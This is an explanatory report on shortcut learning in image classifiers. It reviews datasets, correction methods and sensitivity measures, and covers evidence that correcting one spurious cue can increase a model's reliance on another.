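# Sensitivity transfer in vision models: whether removing one learned shortcut changes the response to other image factors

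## What is a learned shortcut, and what could happen to the rest of the model when it is removed?

An image classifier assigns a photograph to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "landbird" or "waterbird". Most current classifiers are neural networks. Training adjusts a network's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match the labels on a large set of example images. A classifier can reach the right label for a reason its builders did not intend, such as labeling a bird a waterbird because there is water behind it. Researchers call such a reason a shortcut and have developed many methods for removing one. This report uses "sensitivity transfer", which is not an established term, to describe a possible side effect of these methods. After a correction for the background, the classifier may also respond differently to other things in the picture, such as a watermark, the bird's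 pose or the light.

### Birds, backgrounds and a watermark

Much of the research uses a dataset called Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) created it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by placing birds from one photograph collection on landscapes from another, so that they could control how often each kind of bird appeared on each kind of background. Of the 4,795 training images, 3,498 show landbirds on land and 1,057 show waterbirds on water, according to the counts in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022). Only 184 show landbirds on water and 56 show waterbirds on land.

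The background here is a factor, meaning a property of the image that can vary while the class stays the same. Pose, colour and lighting are also factors. Images with the same label and factor values form a group, so Waterbirds has four groups. A rule that used only the background would label 4,555 of the training images (95%) correctly.

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, added a second factor, a semi-transparent "© PHOTOSTOCK" watermark that appears mostly in photographs of one class. The background matches the bird's class in 95% of training photographs, and the watermark's presence or absence matches it in 90%. A similar shortcut occurs in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled web images. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found that many of its training photographs of cartons carry a watermark, and that networks use it to recognise cartons.

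Training works on an average. The network f, with weights θ, turns each image x into one score per class. A loss function ℓ compares those scores with the true label y. It is close to zero when the right class has a confident score and large when a wrong class does. The procedure then changes the weights in small steps that reduce

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big),$$

the mean loss over the n training images. Ordinary training means doing this and nothing more. Papers call it empirical risk minimisation, or ERM.

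Sagawa and colleagues measured a Waterbirds classifier's accuracy at 97.3% on new images mixed in the same proportions as the training set, but 60.0% in the group where it did worst. The second figure, called worst-group accuracy, is the field's usual measure of how much harm a shortcut does. Alavi found a similar pattern in data with two shortcuts. Accuracy was 98.9% on familiar data, 91.9% when only the background was misleading, 97.3% when only the watermark was, and 66.5% when both were.

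### Why ordinary training picks up the shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data drawn from the same source as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically from it. Most later work starts from this definition. In the paper's toy example, a network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. At least three rules would solve this task, based on shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or position. As long as the test images follow the same layout, the test score does not show which one the network learned. When the researchers moved the shapes to other corners, accuracy dropped to chance, which showed that the network had learned position.

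Nothing in those training images marks shape as the intended rule. Similarly, cows in photographs mostly stand on grass, so the images don't show whether the label refers to the animal or the background. Geirhos and colleagues describe another case, a pneumonia detector that learned to recognise a metal token one hospital placed on its X-rays and then based its predictions on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

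*Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that ordinary training favours an attribute that correlates closely with the label and is simpler to learn than the object itself. How easy an attribute is to learn depends on the model as well as the image. The star-and-moon network could use position because it was fully connected, with every pixel feeding every unit of the first layer. A convolutional network applies the same small filters everywhere in the image, so it could not have used position in that way. Once an easy attribute accounts for most of the labels, the loss on those images is small, and training does little to move the weights towards anything harder.

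Averaging the loss over all images also matters, because the 56 waterbirds on land are only 1.2% of the training images, and a network can get most of them wrong and still have a low mean loss. Sagawa and colleagues ran ordinary training with a penalty on large weights that was strong enough to stop the network from fitting every image. Accuracy on the training images was 97.6% overall but 35.7% in the worst group. Without the strong penalty, the network fitted every training image, including those in the rare groups, but still misclassified 40% of new images from its worst group, presumably because it had fitted the rare training images using details peculiar to them.

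A core feature, unlike a shortcut, is the evidence that makes a label correct. In Waterbirds, the core features are the bird's shape and plumage. A network that relies on the background may still have learned these features. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on Waterbirds and tested them on birds against plain grey. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. It rose from 38.4% to 94% even for a network trained without any birds on the "wrong" background. The networks had information about the bird, but their last layer gave the background too much weight relative to it. They had already been trained on ImageNet, which presumably helped.

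Which features count as core depends on how the task is defined. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", and a field guide might reasonably list habitat as evidence of a bird's species. A shortcut can also carry real information. If a bird is blurred or half hidden, the water behind it improves the guess for as long as the correlation lasts, so Alavi treats some loss of accuracy on familiar data as a trade-off for ignoring the background. There is no single accepted formal definition of a shortcut, according to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026). In this report, a shortcut is a factor that the model has learned to use and that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere.

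The problem persists in larger models. CLIP is a network that OpenAI trained on captioned images from the web, and many developers now use it unchanged as the first stage of a classifier. In *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on CLIP's output for UrbanCars, a dataset that Li and colleagues built with two shortcuts. The classifier was right on 81.18% of test images overall but on 38.71% in the worst group.

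### How researchers correct a shortcut

A correction is any change to the data, training or weights meant to reduce reliance on a shortcut. That shortcut is the targeted factor, and every other factor is untargeted. Most corrections are one of four kinds.

The oldest approach changes how much each group counts. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, replaces the average loss with the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

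$$\min_\theta\;\max_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \hat P_g}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big],$$

where $\hat P_g$ stands for the training images in group g. Sagawa and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 84.6% this way, though only in combination with the strong weight penalty; with standard settings they got 76.9%. Subsampling is cruder. It discards images until the groups are equal in size, which on Waterbirds means keeping 56 from each. Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, found that plain balancing of this sort, or the equivalent reweighting, did as well as the more elaborate methods of the time.

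Augmentation varies the shortcut itself. The developer pastes each bird onto random backgrounds, or stamps the watermark onto photographs at random, so that the background or watermark no longer predicts the label.

In last-layer retraining, Kirichenko and colleagues keep the features the network computes from an image and refit only the final layer on a small balanced dataset. This layer computes class scores as weighted combinations of those features.

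Editing changes a trained network directly. According to *Reactive Model Correction* (2024), many editing methods treat the shortcut as a direction in the network's internal representation. The network turns each image into a long list of numbers, which is a point in a space of many dimensions, and the point moves along a certain direction as the shortcut appears or disappears. The methods then cancel movement along that direction. An edit can be as small as changing one weight, as in *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025).

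### What can happen to the factors nobody targeted

Sensitivity is how much the model's output changes when one factor changes and everything else stays fixed. Suppose that adding a watermark to a photograph raises the model's score for "waterbird" by 2 points. A developer then corrects the model's reliance on backgrounds and repeats the test. If the watermark now raises the score by 3 points, or by only 1, sensitivity transfer has occurred, because the model's sensitivity to the watermark changed even though the correction didn't target it. If the watermark still raises the score by 2 points, there was no transfer.

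Geirhos and colleagues wrote that "using a certain set of features creates insensitivity towards other features," which gives some reason to expect that a model deprived of one feature will become more sensitive to others. They mention an Amazon hiring tool that had learned to prefer men. Removing applicants' names did not help, because the tool could infer gender from the names of all-women colleges. The tool was still relying on the same factor, though, whereas a vision model that relied more on a watermark after a background correction would have shifted to a different one.

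A fall in sensitivity to another factor can be helpful or harmful. If correcting for the background also made the network less responsive to the watermark, the developer would get that benefit without a separate correction. But *Reactive Model Correction* gives the example of a horse detector that has learned to use the hurdles in show-jumping photographs. Suppressing the direction for "hurdle" also affects the direction for "stripes", which the detector needs to tell a horse from a zebra.

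A developer who tests only the factor that a correction targeted assumes that the model's response to other factors has not changed. How reasonable this assumption is depends on what "unrelated" means when applied to another factor, and it can mean at least three things.

The other factor may also predict the label in the training data, as the watermark does. In Alavi's training photographs, the watermark and the lake are each correlated with the bird's class. Even if they vary independently among birds of the same class, they indicate the same class in 86% of the photographs. A network corrected for relying on one can therefore still reduce its training loss by relying on the other.

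Pose, by contrast, holds no information about the label if both kinds of bird face left and right equally often. The loss then doesn't directly reward the network for using pose, so a change in sensitivity to it would need some other explanation. Such changes do seem to occur. In *ImageNet-X*, Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022) had annotators record sixteen factors for each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, and then trained networks with different augmentations. Randomly altering the colours of the training images made the networks more robust to colour and brightness but less robust to pose. In natural photographs, however, a factor is seldom wholly independent of the label. In the same annotations, pose varied more among dogs than among other classes.

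A correction can also physically alter other factors in the training images. Blurring removes most of their texture, and Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found, as expected, that networks trained on blurred images were less affected by unusual textures. Random cropping cuts away background and changes how large the object appears. If someone blurs images for another purpose and sensitivity to texture falls, that is a direct effect of the blurring and not evidence that the network moved its reliance from one factor to another.

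Factors can also overlap inside the network, regardless of how they are related in the photographs. Mertia and colleagues used text descriptions to find the directions in CLIP that represent the two UrbanCars shortcuts, the background and a second object beside the car. The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.58, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means the same direction. Because of this overlap, an edit that removes one direction also changes the other.

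### What researchers call it

The literature has no common name for these effects, and the existing terms cover different parts of them. The best known is the Whac-A-Mole effect, named after the game in which hitting one mole brings up another. Li and colleagues introduced it for cases where mitigating one shortcut amplifies reliance on others. They observed larger errors when the other shortcut misleads, but errors and sensitivity need not change together. *ImageNet-X* uses the term "spill-over effects" and includes factors that were never shortcuts. People who edit networks use the term "collateral damage", which in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) means the harmful suppression of concepts entangled with the one the edit removes.

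The most recent of the names, bias substitution, comes from work on language models. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) penalised long answers in the reward used to train a language model. Mean answer length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as they intended, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41.

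## How can a change in sensitivity to one factor be measured?

Sensitivity transfer is a difference between two models, so a researcher has to train one model with the correction and one without, then compare how they respond to each factor. Researchers measure this response in several ways, and some of the measures can change even when the response does not.

### Training with and without the correction

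The experiment needs test images in which the factors vary independently, even if they were correlated in training. In the UrbanCars training set, 90.25% of the images show a car with both its usual background and its usual companion object, such as a fire hydrant beside an urban car or a cow beside a country car. Only 0.25% show a car with neither. A test set with those proportions would contain too few unusual images to separate the two shortcuts, so Li and colleagues built a test set in which every combination is equally common.

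The two models should differ only in the correction. When Youbi Idrissi and colleagues compared augmentations for *ImageNet-X*, every run used the same network, training procedure and image order, and made 80 passes through the data. They changed only the strength of the augmentation and the random seed. If a correction involves extra training, the uncorrected model needs the same amount. Alavi acknowledges that one comparison lacked this control.

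The seed determines the random parts of training, such as the network's starting weights. Two uncorrected networks with different seeds can rely on different image factors. When Alavi trained networks on images with eight shortcuts and checked three seeds, only one of the three networks clearly used a faint striped pattern. With a single pair of networks, researchers could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of the correction, so they need to repeat the comparison over several seeds.

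The last step is to measure how sensitive both models are to every factor, including those the correction did not target. Alavi did this with small photographs of cats and dogs, adding four artificial shortcuts to each: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and faint stripes. Each shortcut matched the label in 95% of the training images. Alavi "covered" a shortcut by varying it at random during training, and trained networks for all 16 combinations of covered shortcuts, from none to all four, with five random seeds each.

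This table compares the uncorrected networks with those for which Alavi covered only the patch. The figures are saliences, which estimate how strongly each factor moves the model's score. In the simple linear model that Alavi analyses, salience is the average size of the change in score when an edit sets the factor to a random value.

| Factor | No correction | Patch covered | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
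| Corner patch (targeted) | 7.52 | 0.14 | −7.38 |
| Colour tint | 3.56 | 2.56 | −1.00 |
| Border | 7.37 | 5.65 | −1.72 |
| Grating | 3.56 | 3.66 | +0.10 |

The correction almost eliminated the response to the patch. It also reduced the response to the tint by 28% and to the border by 23%, but hardly changed the response to the grating. If the reductions for the tint and border exceed the normal variation between seeds, they are downward sensitivity transfer. A general loss of confidence in the network would also reduce these responses, but it should have reduced the response to the grating too.

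### Accuracy per cue

A researcher can measure sensitivity without editing any images by showing the model images whose cues point to different classes and checking which cue its answer matches. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) introduced an experiment of this kind, called WCST-ML after the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a psychological test of how flexibly people switch between sorting rules.

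In the training images, size, shape and colour each identify the class. For example, everything in class 1 might be small, everything in class 2 a triangle and everything in class 3 blue, with each class also having its own value for the other two cues. A network could therefore reach perfect training accuracy using any one of the cues. The researchers then test it on a small blue triangle. It will predict class 1 if it uses size, class 2 if it uses shape and class 3 if it uses colour.

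With K cues that each take L values, the accuracy for cue k is

$$\mathrm{acc}_k=\frac{1}{L^K}\sum_{i_1,\dots,i_K}\Pr\big[f(X_{i_1,\dots,i_K})=i_k\big],$$

where $X_{i_1,\dots,i_K}$ is an image with those cue values. This is the proportion of answers that match cue k when every combination is equally common. A network that follows only colour scores 100% for colour and 1/L for shape, because the two agree in one combination out of every L. With three classes, a score of 33.3% for shape therefore means that the network is ignoring shape.

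The network gives only one answer per image, so when two cues indicate different classes, the answer can match at most one of them. With two cues and three classes, the accuracies for the cues therefore cannot add up to more than 133.3%. Accuracy per cue is awkward for studying corrections because it shows which cue determines the answer, but not how strongly each cue affects the score. Suppose colour adds 3 points to a class's score and shape adds 1. The network then follows colour on every image where the two disagree. If a correction removes colour's 3 points, the network follows shape on all of those images, and accuracy for shape rises from 33.3% to 100%, even though shape still adds only 1 point.

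This method also covers only the cues that someone has labelled. Scimeca and colleagues trained networks on photographs of faces in which age, gender and ethnicity all predicted the class. The networks classified new faces perfectly when these cues agreed as they had in training, but none of the three fully accounted for the networks' answers, and the researchers suspected that the networks also used another cue.

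*DiagViB-6* (Eulig, Saranrittichai and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark with more factors and finer control. Each image shows a handwritten digit on a grey background, and a program sets the digit's position, hue, lightness, size, shape and texture separately. The available values allow 54,000 combinations. For each experiment, the researchers select three values per factor and train a network to predict one factor, such as shape. They correlate a second factor, such as hue, with the first and let the other four vary at random. The six factors give 30 possible pairs of predicted factor and shortcut, and the researchers run each pair with five random selections of values.

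Researchers can also vary the correlation between hue and shape in the training images, from none, where hue doesn't predict shape, to perfect, where each shape appears in only one hue. Between these extremes, they add new combinations of shape and hue, or let 5%, 10% or 20% of the images depart from the usual pairing. The test images use combinations that were missing or rare in training. When the training correlation was perfect, the test images never show a shape in its training hue, so a network that classifies by hue scores close to zero rather than the 33.3% it would get in WCST-ML.

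The condition without a shortcut is a necessary baseline. In this condition, a ResNet-18, a fairly small standard network, predicted five of the factors with at least 99% accuracy, but texture with only 62%. If its accuracy on texture is low when a shortcut is present, that is partly because texture is hard to learn even without one.

Eulig and colleagues used the benchmark mainly to compare types of network. A researcher could also use its image generator to study sensitivity transfer, by correcting for hue and then testing the response to the four factors that were never correlated with the label. The benchmark cannot show which factors make the strongest shortcuts in general because, as Eulig and colleagues point out, they chose the values for each factor arbitrarily. A slightly different set of hues, for example, might have been harder to tell apart.

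### The gap

Li and colleagues use a simpler measure for UrbanCars. The gap for a shortcut s is

$$\mathrm{gap}_s=\mathrm{acc}(G_s)-\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}},$$

where $G_s$ contains the images in which only that shortcut is misleading. The term $\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}$ is accuracy on data distributed like the training set ("in distribution"). A gap of zero means that the misleading shortcut costs the model no accuracy.

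Li and colleagues report separate gaps for the background, the companion object and both together. They argue that worst-group accuracy is not enough when there are two shortcuts, because the worst group is usually the one in which both are misleading. A correction could raise accuracy in that group but lower it when only the companion object is misleading.

The gap is the difference between two accuracies, so it can shrink because the model gets worse on ordinary images. This happened when Li and colleagues used subsampling to balance UrbanCars for both shortcuts. The accuracies in the last two rows are calculated from the gaps they report.

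| UrbanCars | Ordinary training | Subsampling with both labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on data like the training set | 97.6% | 71.1% |
| Background gap | −15.3 | −4.7 |
| Accuracy when only the background misleads | 82.3% | 66.4% |
| Accuracy when both shortcuts mislead | 28.4% | 64.8% |

Subsampling reduced the background gap, a measure of the harm from misleading backgrounds, by about two thirds. But the subsampled network classified fewer images with misleading backgrounds correctly than the ordinary network did. Equalising the groups leaves only about 1% of the training images, which probably explains why the subsampled network did worse on all familiar images. Subsampling helped a great deal when both shortcuts were misleading. Readers can see both effects only if a paper reports the accuracies alongside the gaps.

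A performance gap also comes from comparing different images, which may differ in more than the shortcut. Weng, Pegios and colleagues, in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, give the example of chest X-rays in which pacemakers often appear with text markers. If a heart-disease classifier does worse on patients without pacemakers, the comparison cannot show whether it was using the pacemaker or the text.

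Testing the same images with and without the factor avoids this problem. When Li and colleagues added a watermark to all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard network, fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. Only the watermark had changed, so it must have caused the fall, though perhaps partly by covering some of the object.

### The error ratio

Changing an object's pose in a photograph is harder. *ImageNet-X* instead relies on annotators, who compared each validation image with three typical images of the same class, the ones that a ResNet-50 had classified correctly with the most confidence. They marked which of sixteen factors differed, including pose, background, colour, lighting, texture and whether something blocked the object. They also described the differences in their own words. After training and a quality check, one person annotated each image.

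Of the 50,000 images, the annotators ticked pose for 39,862 and background for 35,467, so at least 25,329 had both. To avoid counting minor differences, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues used a language model to choose one top factor for each image, the ticked factor whose name was closest in meaning to the annotator's description. Pose was the top factor for 15,031 images, but "multiple objects" was the top factor for only 41, so a few mistakes on those images can change the result for that factor a lot.

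For each factor they then calculated

$$\text{error ratio}=\frac{1-\text{accuracy on images with the factor}}{1-\text{overall accuracy}}.$$

A ratio of 2 for a factor means the model makes mistakes on images with that factor twice as often as it does overall. For example, a Vision Transformer with 84% accuracy had ratios of just over 2 for texture, blocked objects and unusual varieties within a class, such as a minivan among cars.

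The ratio is useful for comparing weaknesses within one model, but it can mislead in comparisons between models. Suppose half the test images have an unusual pose and half an unusual colour. A model gets 10% of the pose images and 30% of the colour images wrong, so its overall error is 20% and the ratios are 0.5 for pose and 1.5 for colour. If a correction reduces the error on colour images to 20%, overall error falls to 15% and the ratio for pose rises to 0.67. The model then appears less robust to pose, even though it still gets 10% of the pose images wrong.

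This is not a quirk of the chosen numbers. If every image belongs to exactly one group, and group g makes up a share $p_g$ of the images, the ratios satisfy

$$\sum_g p_g\,\text{ratio}_g=1,$$

because the errors in all the groups add up to the total errors. When one group's ratio falls, at least one other ratio has to rise. Since *ImageNet-X* assigns one top factor per image, the rule applies there too, with any images that have no top factor forming a group of their own. A higher ratio for pose after a colour augmentation, which Youbi Idrissi and colleagues did find, is therefore weak evidence of a spill-over unless the error rate on pose images rose as well.

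Mistakes in ImageNet's labels also affect the ratio. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found that the labels were least accurate for roughly the same factors where the best models did worst. Some of the models' apparent errors may be correct answers scored against wrong labels.

### The change in the model's score after an edit

The measure closest to the definition of sensitivity compares the model's scores before and after an edit. The logit margin is the raw score for the correct class minus the score for its strongest rival:

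$$m(x)=f_y(x)-\max_{c\neq y}f_c(x).$$

If $T_k$ is an edit that changes only factor k, the mean change in margin over n test images is

$$S_k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|\,m(T_k(x_i))-m(x_i)\,\big|.$$

A researcher calculates $S_k$ for the corrected and the uncorrected model, using the same images and edits. The difference between the two values is the sensitivity transfer for that factor.

The margin reveals changes that accuracy can miss. In Alavi's images with eight shortcuts, changing any one of them altered at most 1.3% of an uncorrected network's answers, because the other seven still indicated the same class. A test based on changed answers found none of the shortcuts in three of the five seeds, while a test based on the margin found all eight in every seed.

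Probabilities have a similar weakness when a model is very confident. With two classes, reducing the margin from 10 to 6 lowers the predicted probability only from 99.995% to 99.75%.

But almost any edit moves the margin a little, so the figure can't be interpreted without a comparison. Weng and colleagues trained three classifiers to detect an enlarged heart, varying how closely pacemakers were correlated with the disease in the training data. They used an image generator to add or remove pacemakers in test X-rays. The classifiers' confidence changed by 0.36 on average when the correlation had been perfect, by 0.15 when it had been weaker, and by 0.12 even when pacemakers had been equally common in both classes. In that last case the increases and decreases nearly cancelled out, which suggests that most of the 0.12 came from side effects of the editing or other noise.

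Alavi compares each edit with harmless ones, called null edits. One test used landbird photographs that a Waterbirds network had classified very confidently. Changing the background lowered the margin by 9.89 on average. A slight change in brightness lowered it by 0.01 and a slight blur by 2.99.

Brightness and blur changes turned out to be too mild to serve as null edits, because photographs with an unusually high margin tend to lose some of it after any large change, even if the model doesn't rely on the factor that was changed. Alavi checked this with placebo edits, such as replacing a background with another of the same type or moving a watermark without removing it. Of 30 placebo edits, 10 wrongly appeared to show reliance on a factor when compared with brightness and blur changes, but none did when Alavi used placebo edits as the comparison.

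*Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) tested language models that accept images. When an edit altered the visual evidence a model had cited, the prediction moved in the expected direction 66.7% of the time. The background level was also high, at 46.1% for random edits and 49.1% for irrelevant edits.

### Choosing the test images

All of these measures require images in which the researcher knows what varies. These images come from four main sources, and the more realistic sources generally offer less control.

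| Test images | Example | What the researcher controls | What remains uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered by a program | DiagViB-6 | Every factor, in any combination | Whether the results hold for photographs |
| Composited from photographs | UrbanCars | The parts pasted together, such as car and background | The pose and lighting within each part, and unnatural joins |
| Photographs annotated by people | ImageNet-X | Which existing images to compare | Other factors that vary along with the one of interest |
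| Edited by an image generator | Weng and colleagues' X-rays | The change requested | Whether the generator makes that change and no other |

Compositing is a reasonable compromise for backgrounds and added objects, because the researcher can swap one part without changing any pixel of the car or bird. It helps little with pose, because the only way to make a bird photographed from the left appear from the right is to mirror it. An image generator can in principle alter pose, age or the weather, but the researcher then has to check the generated images.

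Some edits fail to change the factor they target. When Alavi used a generator to replace backgrounds and other shortcuts, the generator damaged the object in at most 0.3% of cases, but only 14–43% of the edits that passed an automatic check changed the type of background. Failed edits make a model look less sensitive than it is. For example, if a background change moves the margin by 10 points but the edit works on only 40% of images, the measured average will be about 4 points.

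Other edits change too much. A generator learns correlations from its training images, so when it removes a pacemaker, it might also make the heart look healthier. Weng and colleagues tried to prevent this by confining each edit to a small region and by using only X-rays of diseased patients to train the classifier that guided the generator. Some edits still changed more than intended.

Recent work on image editing offers ways to check whether an edit changed only what was intended. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) aligns the original and edited images and measures whether the differences are concentrated in the intended region. *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (2026) counts an edit as valid only if the image is usable, the requested change is there, nothing else has changed and the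 quality is acceptable. Two readers who did not know which method had produced each X-ray judged the results of 240 editing requests this way. A request counted as a failure if the generator produced nothing usable.

An editor can also leave traces across the whole image, and a model might respond to those. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) uses a control in which the same editor is told to preserve the content, so any differences come from the editor itself. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) has the generator redraw the unedited images as well, so both sides of the comparison carry the same traces. Filtering out bad edits leaves fewer images, and those may be the ones that were easiest to edit. In *Counterfactual Tests*, only 209 of 400 candidates passed the automatic filters.

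## Does correcting one shortcut make errors from another one worse?

Correcting one shortcut often increases errors from another, and in the best-known experiment the increase was large. Li and colleagues corrected networks for one of the two shortcuts in UrbanCars, using labels for that shortcut alone, and errors from the other shortcut increased every time. Their results for ordinary ImageNet photographs are much weaker. A later test on CLIP found a case where correcting one shortcut reduced errors from another.

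### Two shortcuts in UrbanCars

The task in UrbanCars is to tell "urban" cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from "country" cars, such as trucks and vans. Li and colleagues pasted each car onto the centre of a background photograph and put a smaller object to its right. Urban backgrounds include alleys and crosswalks, and country backgrounds include forest roads and desert roads. The urban objects include stop signs and parking meters, and the country objects are cows, horses and sheep.

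The background and the companion object each match the type of car in 95% of the 8,000 training images. They vary independently among cars of the same type. Two types of car, two kinds of background and two kinds of object make eight groups.

With ordinary training, a ResNet-50 had a gap of −15.3 points when only the background was misleading, −11.2 when only the object was, and −69.2 when both were. When both were misleading, its accuracy was far below the 50% expected from guessing.

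If the two harms added together, the gap with both shortcuts misleading would be about −26.5. The actual gap is much larger because when only one shortcut is misleading, the other usually still favors the right answer. For example, when a truck stands in an alley next to a cow, the cow still suggests "country" and often keeps the answer right. If a parking meter replaces the cow, only the truck itself suggests "country".

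### Correcting only the shortcut that has labels

A developer may know about one shortcut but not the other. To imitate this, Li and colleagues gave each correction method labels for only the background or only the object. They also used only those labels to decide when to stop training.

With background labels, group DRO uses only four groups, defined by car and background. In each group, the companion object matches the car in about 95% of the images, so the network can still reduce its loss by using the object.

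The researchers tested group DRO, subsampling, last-layer retraining and domain-independent training, which gives the network separate class scores for each value of the labelled shortcut. The last column of this table is the sum of the accuracy on familiar data and the gap for both shortcuts.

| Training | Background gap | Object gap | Accuracy when both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **With background labels** | | | |
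| Ordinary | −14.6 | −11.3 | 29.3% |
| Group DRO | −4.2 | −26.9 | 39.5% |
| Domain-independent | +2.2 | −27.0 | 69.5% |
| Subsampling | +1.3 | −36.4 | 56.8% |
| Last-layer retraining | −9.8 | −13.6 | 38.5% |
| **With object labels** | | | |
| Ordinary | −15.4 | −11.0 | 28.8% |
| Group DRO | −31.4 | −0.5 | 40.8% |
| Domain-independent | −36.1 | +2.8 | 58.4% |
| Subsampling | −60.2 | +2.5 | 30.7% |
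| Last-layer retraining | −19.1 | −8.6 | 32.5% |

All eight corrections narrowed the gap for the labelled shortcut and widened the gap for the other one. The increase ranged from 2.3 points for last-layer retraining with background labels to 44.8 points for subsampling with object labels. With labels for both shortcuts, all four methods narrowed both gaps, which suggests that the missing labels caused the increase.

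The same correction can help one group of images and harm another. In every case, accuracy rose on images where both shortcuts were misleading. With group DRO using background labels, for example, it rose from 29.3% to 39.5% on those images and from 83.2% to 91.8% when only the background was misleading, but fell from 86.5% to 69.1% when only the object was misleading. The corrected network did better on trucks in alleys next to parking meters, but worse on trucks on forest roads next to parking meters.

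The reported figures imply that this network's overall accuracy, on a test set with every combination equally common, was about 74.6% both before and after the correction. Group DRO shifted errors between combinations without reducing their total number. Someone looking only at worst-group accuracy would still have seen an improvement.

Other corrections did change overall accuracy. By the same calculation, domain-independent training with background labels raised it to about 82.5%, while subsampling with object labels lowered it from about 74% to 64%.

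That subsampled network got 32.9% of images right when only the background was misleading and 30.7% when the object was misleading too. The object now barely affected its accuracy, but the network gave the wrong answer that matched the background about two thirds of the time.

With object labels, subsampling leaves about 800 of the 8,000 training images. Only about 40 of those have a misleading background, compared with 400 in the full set. The network therefore had far fewer examples showing that the background can be wrong, and some of the extra errors may come from the smaller dataset. Training another network on 800 randomly chosen images would help separate the effect of having less data from the effect of correcting the shortcut. Lack of data can't explain the whole effect, because group DRO keeps every image and still widened the background gap to −31.4.

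Li and colleagues averaged six runs of each UrbanCars experiment but do not report how much the runs varied. Their test set has 500 images, so only about 125 have a misleading background and a helpful object, and each accounts for 0.8 points. Group DRO's 15.6-point increase in the object gap corresponds to an average of about 20 images per run and is unlikely to be due to chance. The 2.3-point increase for last-layer retraining corresponds to about three images and is less certain.

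### Corrections without shortcut labels

Several methods try to identify images with a misleading shortcut so that nobody has to label them. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains one network briefly and records which training images it gets wrong. It then trains a second network that sees those images many more times, assuming that a shortcut misled the first network on them. EIIL also starts with a briefly trained network but uses it to divide the images into groups.

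The results depended heavily on how long the first network trained. One epoch is one pass through the training images.

| Method | Background gap | Object gap | Accuracy when both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −15.3 | −11.2 | 28.4% |
| JTT, one epoch | −8.1 | −13.3 | 55.8% |
| JTT, two epochs | −23.3 | −5.3 | 42.5% |
| EIIL, one epoch | −4.2 | −24.7 | 50.6% |
| EIIL, two epochs | −21.5 | −6.8 | 45.9% |

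With one epoch, both methods reduced the harm from misleading backgrounds and increased the harm from misleading objects. With two epochs, the pattern reversed.

To find out why, Li and colleagues used images in which the three cues varied independently to check which cue an ordinary network's answers matched during training. After one epoch, the answers matched the background in 82.6% of images, the companion object in 60.6% and the car in 55.2%. So at this stage the network's mistakes are mostly on images with misleading backgrounds. When JTT repeats those images, the background becomes less useful to the second network, but the companion object still usually indicates the right answer.

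After two epochs, the network's answers matched the background and the object about equally often, roughly 71% of the time for each. The researchers conclude that the network learns the shortcuts at different times, so no single stopping point reveals both. This fits the reversal but may not fully explain it. If the network relied on both cues about equally after two epochs, its mistakes should have included both kinds of misleading image, and the correction should have been more even.

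Training JTT's first network for 40 to 60 epochs hardly changed either gap. By then it had presumably learned most of the training images, including the unusual ones, so it made few useful mistakes.

Alavi reran JTT on UrbanCars with three seeds and also found a trade-off between the two shortcuts. Worst-group accuracy rose from 20.0% to 71.2% and the background gap closed, but the object gap widened to −16.4.

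Some methods narrowed one gap without widening the other. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, slightly narrowed all three gaps. Spectral decoupling, which penalises large class scores, narrowed the object gap from −11.2 to −3.6 and left the background gap almost unchanged at −15.0.

Li and colleagues also count some very small changes as amplification. One method trains on copies of the images in which grey fills the car's area or random noise replaces everything around it. This method eliminated the object gap and raised accuracy on images where both shortcuts mislead from 28.4% to 77.4%. The researchers list it as amplifying the background shortcut because the background gap went from −15.3 to −16.0, a change equivalent to less than one test image.

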